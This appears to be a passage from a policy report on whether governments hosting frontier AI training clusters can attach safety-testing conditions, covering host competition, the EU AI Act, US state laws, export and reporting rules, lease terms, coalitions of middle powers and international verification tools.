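Competition between hosts makes it harder for a government to set safety standards. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that delay affects a data center's value more than energy prices or taxes do. In their model, a one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth among possible hosts, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. They estimate that each month of delay costs a 100-megawatt site about $45 million. A host that required a long safety review before construction would probably lose projects to one that did not.

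Hosts could avoid most of this disadvantage by applying safety duties only once the site is running. A duty to report dangerous incidents, for example, need not delay construction. Lax rules also have limited appeal to labs, because a lab that sells its models in Europe has to meet European rules wherever it trains them. Competition between hosts is therefore more likely to weaken slow permitting requirements than safety rules in general.

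### Does the host want stricter safety, and can it judge it?

Some governments outside the United States and China have expertise in testing models. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and tries to break their safeguards. Singapore's testing toolkit, AI Verify, lists specific technical attacks to try.

But a host has less reason to demand safety than it may seem. It receives the rent and investment, while a dangerous model could also harm people in other countries. If its sovereign fund owns shares in the lab, a delayed release costs the government money. The host may also worry that strict rules would annoy the country that licenses chip exports to it.

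*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the rules of nineteen countries and the European Union, chosen because they matter to AI regulation but have no frontier developer of their own. It identifies 136 provisions on evaluating general-purpose AI or verifying claims about it, only six of them in binding law. Ninety of the 136 provided for self-assessment. Most provisions that called for a safety test did not specify what counted as passing.

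The UAE had fifteen of these provisions. They were central bank guidance for financial firms, advisory ethics principles and a certification scheme in a Dubai financial zone. None imposed a binding duty on developers of frontier models. Schwab and colleagues studied published rules rather than hosting contracts, so their study would not show whether the Emirati government privately asked OpenAI for more.

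Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions had a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's could act on what it found. The British institute tests models that companies choose to submit and has no legal power to make those companies change anything. If Britain hosted a large training cluster, it could judge a model's safety better than most hosts, but it would still need a law or contract to act on a bad result.

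Suppliers could help hosts that lack testers. *America's AI Exports Program*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States include evaluation capabilities in the AI packages it exports. Those capabilities would help a host judge models but wouldn't make it want stricter rules.

The last of the four premises has the least evidence. There is little sign that the governments competing to host large clusters want to use them to make models safer. These clusters still matter for the newest models, and some labs may become dependent on a host.

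### What existing safety laws attach to

The strictest safety laws for frontier models apply to the companies that develop or sell them. The EU's AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, even if the company has no office in Europe. It has extra rules for models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

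A lab that sold such a model in Paris would owe all of these duties even if it had trained the model in Abu Dhabi. Because the act generally exempts development work before a model reaches the market, a lab could train one in Paris and owe almost none of them if it never offered the model in the EU.

Three American states have also put duties on developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the New York and California laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois one.

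| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies placing general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties for systemic risk | Test models, reduce risks and report serious incidents | August 2025 for these duties |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a safety framework (large developers only), report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
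| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | January 2027 |

A California lab can't escape SB 53 by renting chips in Abu Dhabi. In practice, the law's reach depends mainly on whether California can enforce it against the company, which is easy when the company has its headquarters in the state.

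Schwab and colleagues found only two binding evaluation duties that apply to the company that built a model, one in the EU AI Act and one in South Korea's AI law. They count only the EU's in their abstract.

There is disagreement about how far the EU's rules affect models sold elsewhere. One view is that a lab can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the required documents only for European customers, at little extra cost. The other is that the EU's Code of Practice calls for safety measures in the model itself, so labs that sign it will find it cheaper to follow the code everywhere than to make a separate European version. The second view seems right about testing, since a lab that has tested a model for Europe doesn't need to repeat the tests for other customers.

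Anton Leicht, whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, argues that enforcing the EU's AI Act against frontier developers is politically fragile because Washington treats control over American AI development as a strategic priority. He thinks states without frontier labs should concentrate on how people use models. A host that imposed rules on an American lab's training would face the same opposition, and most hosts have a much smaller market than the EU to bargain with.

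### Reporting rules tied to machines

The United States has also tried to regulate the computers themselves. Biden's 2023 order required companies to report any large computing cluster they acquired, developed or possessed, including its location and total computing power. Until officials chose another definition, the requirement covered clusters in a single data center with fast internal connections and a rated speed above 10²⁰ operations per second. The first stage of Stargate UAE is rated at about five times that speed.

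In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The proposal covered only "U.S. persons", so G42, the likely owner of the chips in Abu Dhabi, would not have had to report them, though an American company that possessed a cluster abroad might have. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal on January 20, 2025, according to *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, before BIS had finished the rule.

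A separate proposal from January 2024 would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify their customers' identities, according to BIS. Providers would also have had to report when a foreign customer's work could produce a large AI model usable for malicious cyber activity. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that a provider could not avoid this reporting duty by deliberately ignoring signs of such work.

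The customer checks were based partly on an order Trump issued in the last days of his first term, so revoking Biden's order left part of their legal basis in place. But the Commerce Department appears never to have finished the rule requiring them. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal in March 2025 in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

The November 2026 rule on remote access brings back part of the idea by making data center operators check for Chinese customers. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop customers from getting around existing restrictions. It therefore doesn't apply when an operator rents 100,000 H100s to an American lab, whether or not the lab tests its models.

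None of these machine-based rules set a safety standard for models. Officials would have learned from cluster reports where large training runs could happen, and from customer checks who might be behind one. Biden's order did require reports of safety test results, but from the developers of the most powerful models, not from the owners of clusters.

### Safety testing as a lease condition

No government is known to have made safety testing or reporting a condition of hosting a foreign lab's training run. Hosting contracts are mostly secret, so such a condition could exist.

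The closest known example is the White House's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), an executive order that Biden signed six days before leaving office. It required the Defense and Energy departments to look for federal land they could lease for frontier data centers. Each data center's owner or operator would have had to sign an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute to "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" on models. The agreement would have covered any model developed, modified, run or stored at the site, so a lab could not have avoided it by doing the early training elsewhere.

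The other lease terms show how much a government can ask for as a landlord. The owners and operators would have had to:

- meet security standards, including for model weights
- obtain enough new clean power to match the data center's use hour by hour
- report who financed the site and the models running there, and limit investors the government considered a security risk
- offer the government access to models for national security work
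- plan to rent spare computing capacity to start-ups and small companies

The evaluation term had two weaknesses. The data center's owner or operator had to sign the agreement, so if the lab was only a tenant, the operator would have needed to put a matching clause in the lab's contract. The order also didn't specify what would happen if a model did badly in an evaluation, so the government could have learned that a model was dangerous without having a clear right to stop it.

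The departments were supposed to finish the lease terms by June 30, 2025. On July 23, Trump revoked that order with a new one, the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The new order also offers federal land, along with loans, grants and faster permits, but doesn't require evaluations. No lease with the earlier order's evaluation requirement is publicly known.

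This example is weak evidence of what the UAE or Norway could demand. The United States was also home to most of the labs and supplied their chips, so a lab had reasons to cooperate beyond the lease.

### What hosts and suppliers have asked for

Governments have attached many conditions to data centers and chips, but the published ones mostly concern other matters:

| Subject | Conditions or promises in host countries | Conditions from the United States as supplier |
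|---|---|---|
| Security | Cybersecurity duties for operators in the EU | Security and reporting requirements for G42 and Humain |
| China | The EU has proposed barring some high-risk suppliers | G42 dropped Huawei, and operators need licenses to serve large Chinese customers |
| Energy | Texas can make large users cut their consumption in an emergency | None known |
| Reserved computing | OpenAI promised Norwegian start-ups and researchers priority | None known |
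| Investment | Part of the OpenAI for Countries program | The UAE promised to invest in American AI infrastructure |
| Safety tests of models | None known | None published |

The most detailed requirements came from the abandoned diffusion rule of January 2025. BIS required approved data center operators to stop depending on advanced Chinese chips, report their own chips twice a year and keep guards who could respond within 15 minutes. Operators also needed procedures to prevent anyone, presumably including the host government, from seizing the chips. They had to limit how fast data could leave through any connection that might expose model weights.

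The list required approved operators to get permission from BIS before training the most capable closed models outside a group of allied countries. Most companies based in those countries could keep no more than 7 percent of their AI computing in any one country outside the group. This would have made it hard for a host such as the UAE to gain a large share of a lab's computing. But none of the conditions required anyone to test how a model behaved.

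The Trump administration later considered a new worldwide system of chip permits. Its draft tied licensing requirements to the size of the planned cluster and would have required foreign companies to invest in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department withdrew the draft in March 2026.

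Host governments often have to accept conditions themselves. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that states without frontier developers may have to limit their cooperation with China or make security commitments to keep their access to AI, as the UAE did. Poorer hosts can have even less leverage. Yu describes a $1 billion data center project in Kenya, involving Microsoft and G42, that stalled over payment guarantees and how much electricity it needed. A government in that position is unlikely to open the negotiations by asking for safety tests.

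A host could make a more modest demand by borrowing another government's standard. For example, its lease could require any lab that trains a frontier model there to follow the EU's Code of Practice, even if the lab never sells the model in Europe. The host wouldn't need to invent its own tests, and a lab that already follows the code would have little extra work. But the host would still need someone able to check the lab's reports, and its standard would be no stricter than the original.

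### Pooling the power of smaller hosts

Host governments could ask for more as a group than any one of them could alone. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers can't match American or Chinese AI individually, but can keep some control over their technology by working together. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls for Britain to promote such cooperation. Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a coalition of democracies, including the United States, that would combine their land, power, money and supply chains.

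These proposals cover much more than safety conditions at data centers. To set a joint condition, the hosts would need to agree on which training runs to cover, which tests to require and who would judge the results. They would also have to share records, so that a lab couldn't avoid the rule by splitting a run between hosts, and they would need a penalty for any host that undercut the others.

The main objection is that countries outside the United States and China don't host enough computing to set safety standards. Together they have about 18 percent of the world's AI compute, and American companies may run more than half of that. Losing access to all 18 percent would hurt AI labs, but they could still train their largest models in the United States.

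Each member would also have a reason to cheat. Suppose six countries required a 60-day review before any large training run, but a seventh didn't. A 100-megawatt site in one of the six would lose nearly $400 million in revenue if its chips stood idle during the review. Labs would prefer the seventh country, and the six might then drop their rule. The six could reduce the cost by letting the chips do other work during the review. They could also test the model after training, but by then the lab might have copied the weights to another country.

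Agreeing on the tests would be difficult too. Schwab and colleagues found four very different approaches to the risk of losing control of an AI system. Emirati ethics principles address AI that hurts or deceives people on its own, while an Australian state's framework covers self-replication and emergency shutdown. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions, and the EU's code bars developers from proceeding in some circumstances. Schwab and colleagues therefore recommend that governments fill the gaps in their own laws without waiting for an international agreement on which capabilities to prohibit.

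The same countries might achieve more as customers than as hosts. A lab can avoid a host's rules by moving its training run to Texas. But if several governments required the same safety tests before a model went on sale, the lab would have to comply or give up customers in those countries, such as hospitals and banks, wherever it trained the model. The EU AI Act works this way, and a government doesn't need a frontier data center to take this approach.

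### Hosts as inspectors for an international agreement

Host governments could also help enforce a training agreement that other states had negotiated. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as one party's ability to attest to another's actions. For frontier AI, this could mean confirming how much computing a training run used, whether the developer ran certain safety tests, or how people use the finished model.

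*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes AI institutions modeled on those that control nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) offers countries civilian nuclear technology if they give up nuclear weapons. In the AI version, a key reward for joining would be access to advanced chips. According to the paper, such institutions would probably take years or decades to build.

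Suppose an agreement banned training runs above 10²⁷ operations unless the model passed certain tests along the way. Each host would have to declare its large data centers, count their chips and let inspectors in. Sastry and colleagues describe several tools that could help:

- An international registry could record who owns each chip.
- Monitoring software could report the type of work a cluster was doing without revealing the data or code.
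- Physical limits on the connections between chips could stop their owners from combining them into a very large cluster.
- Chips could require digital approval from several parties before a large run could start.

The last tool would give a host the most power. If the host held one of the digital keys, it could refuse to approve a run until it had seen the test results, instead of threatening to cut the electricity. But the chips would have to support this, so their designers and the supplier state would need to agree first.

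Sastry and colleagues also warn that monitoring could expose private data or commercial secrets, and that whoever controlled the approval system would gain a great deal of power. They say strict controls would give countries a reason to buy or build chips outside the system. A government could also hide a cluster, though a very large one would be hard to conceal.

Another objection is that more than four-fifths of the world's AI compute is in the United States and China, the two countries whose compliance matters most. Perfect inspections everywhere else would leave that compute unchecked, so an agreement would depend on whether both governments accepted inspectors at home.

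Smaller hosts might be useful in such an agreement because neither the United States nor China would trust the other's inspectors. For example, the two could agree to do certain very large runs only in a third country, whose officials would hold one of the keys. The host could then stop a run that had failed its tests, but only because both countries had agreed to give it that power.
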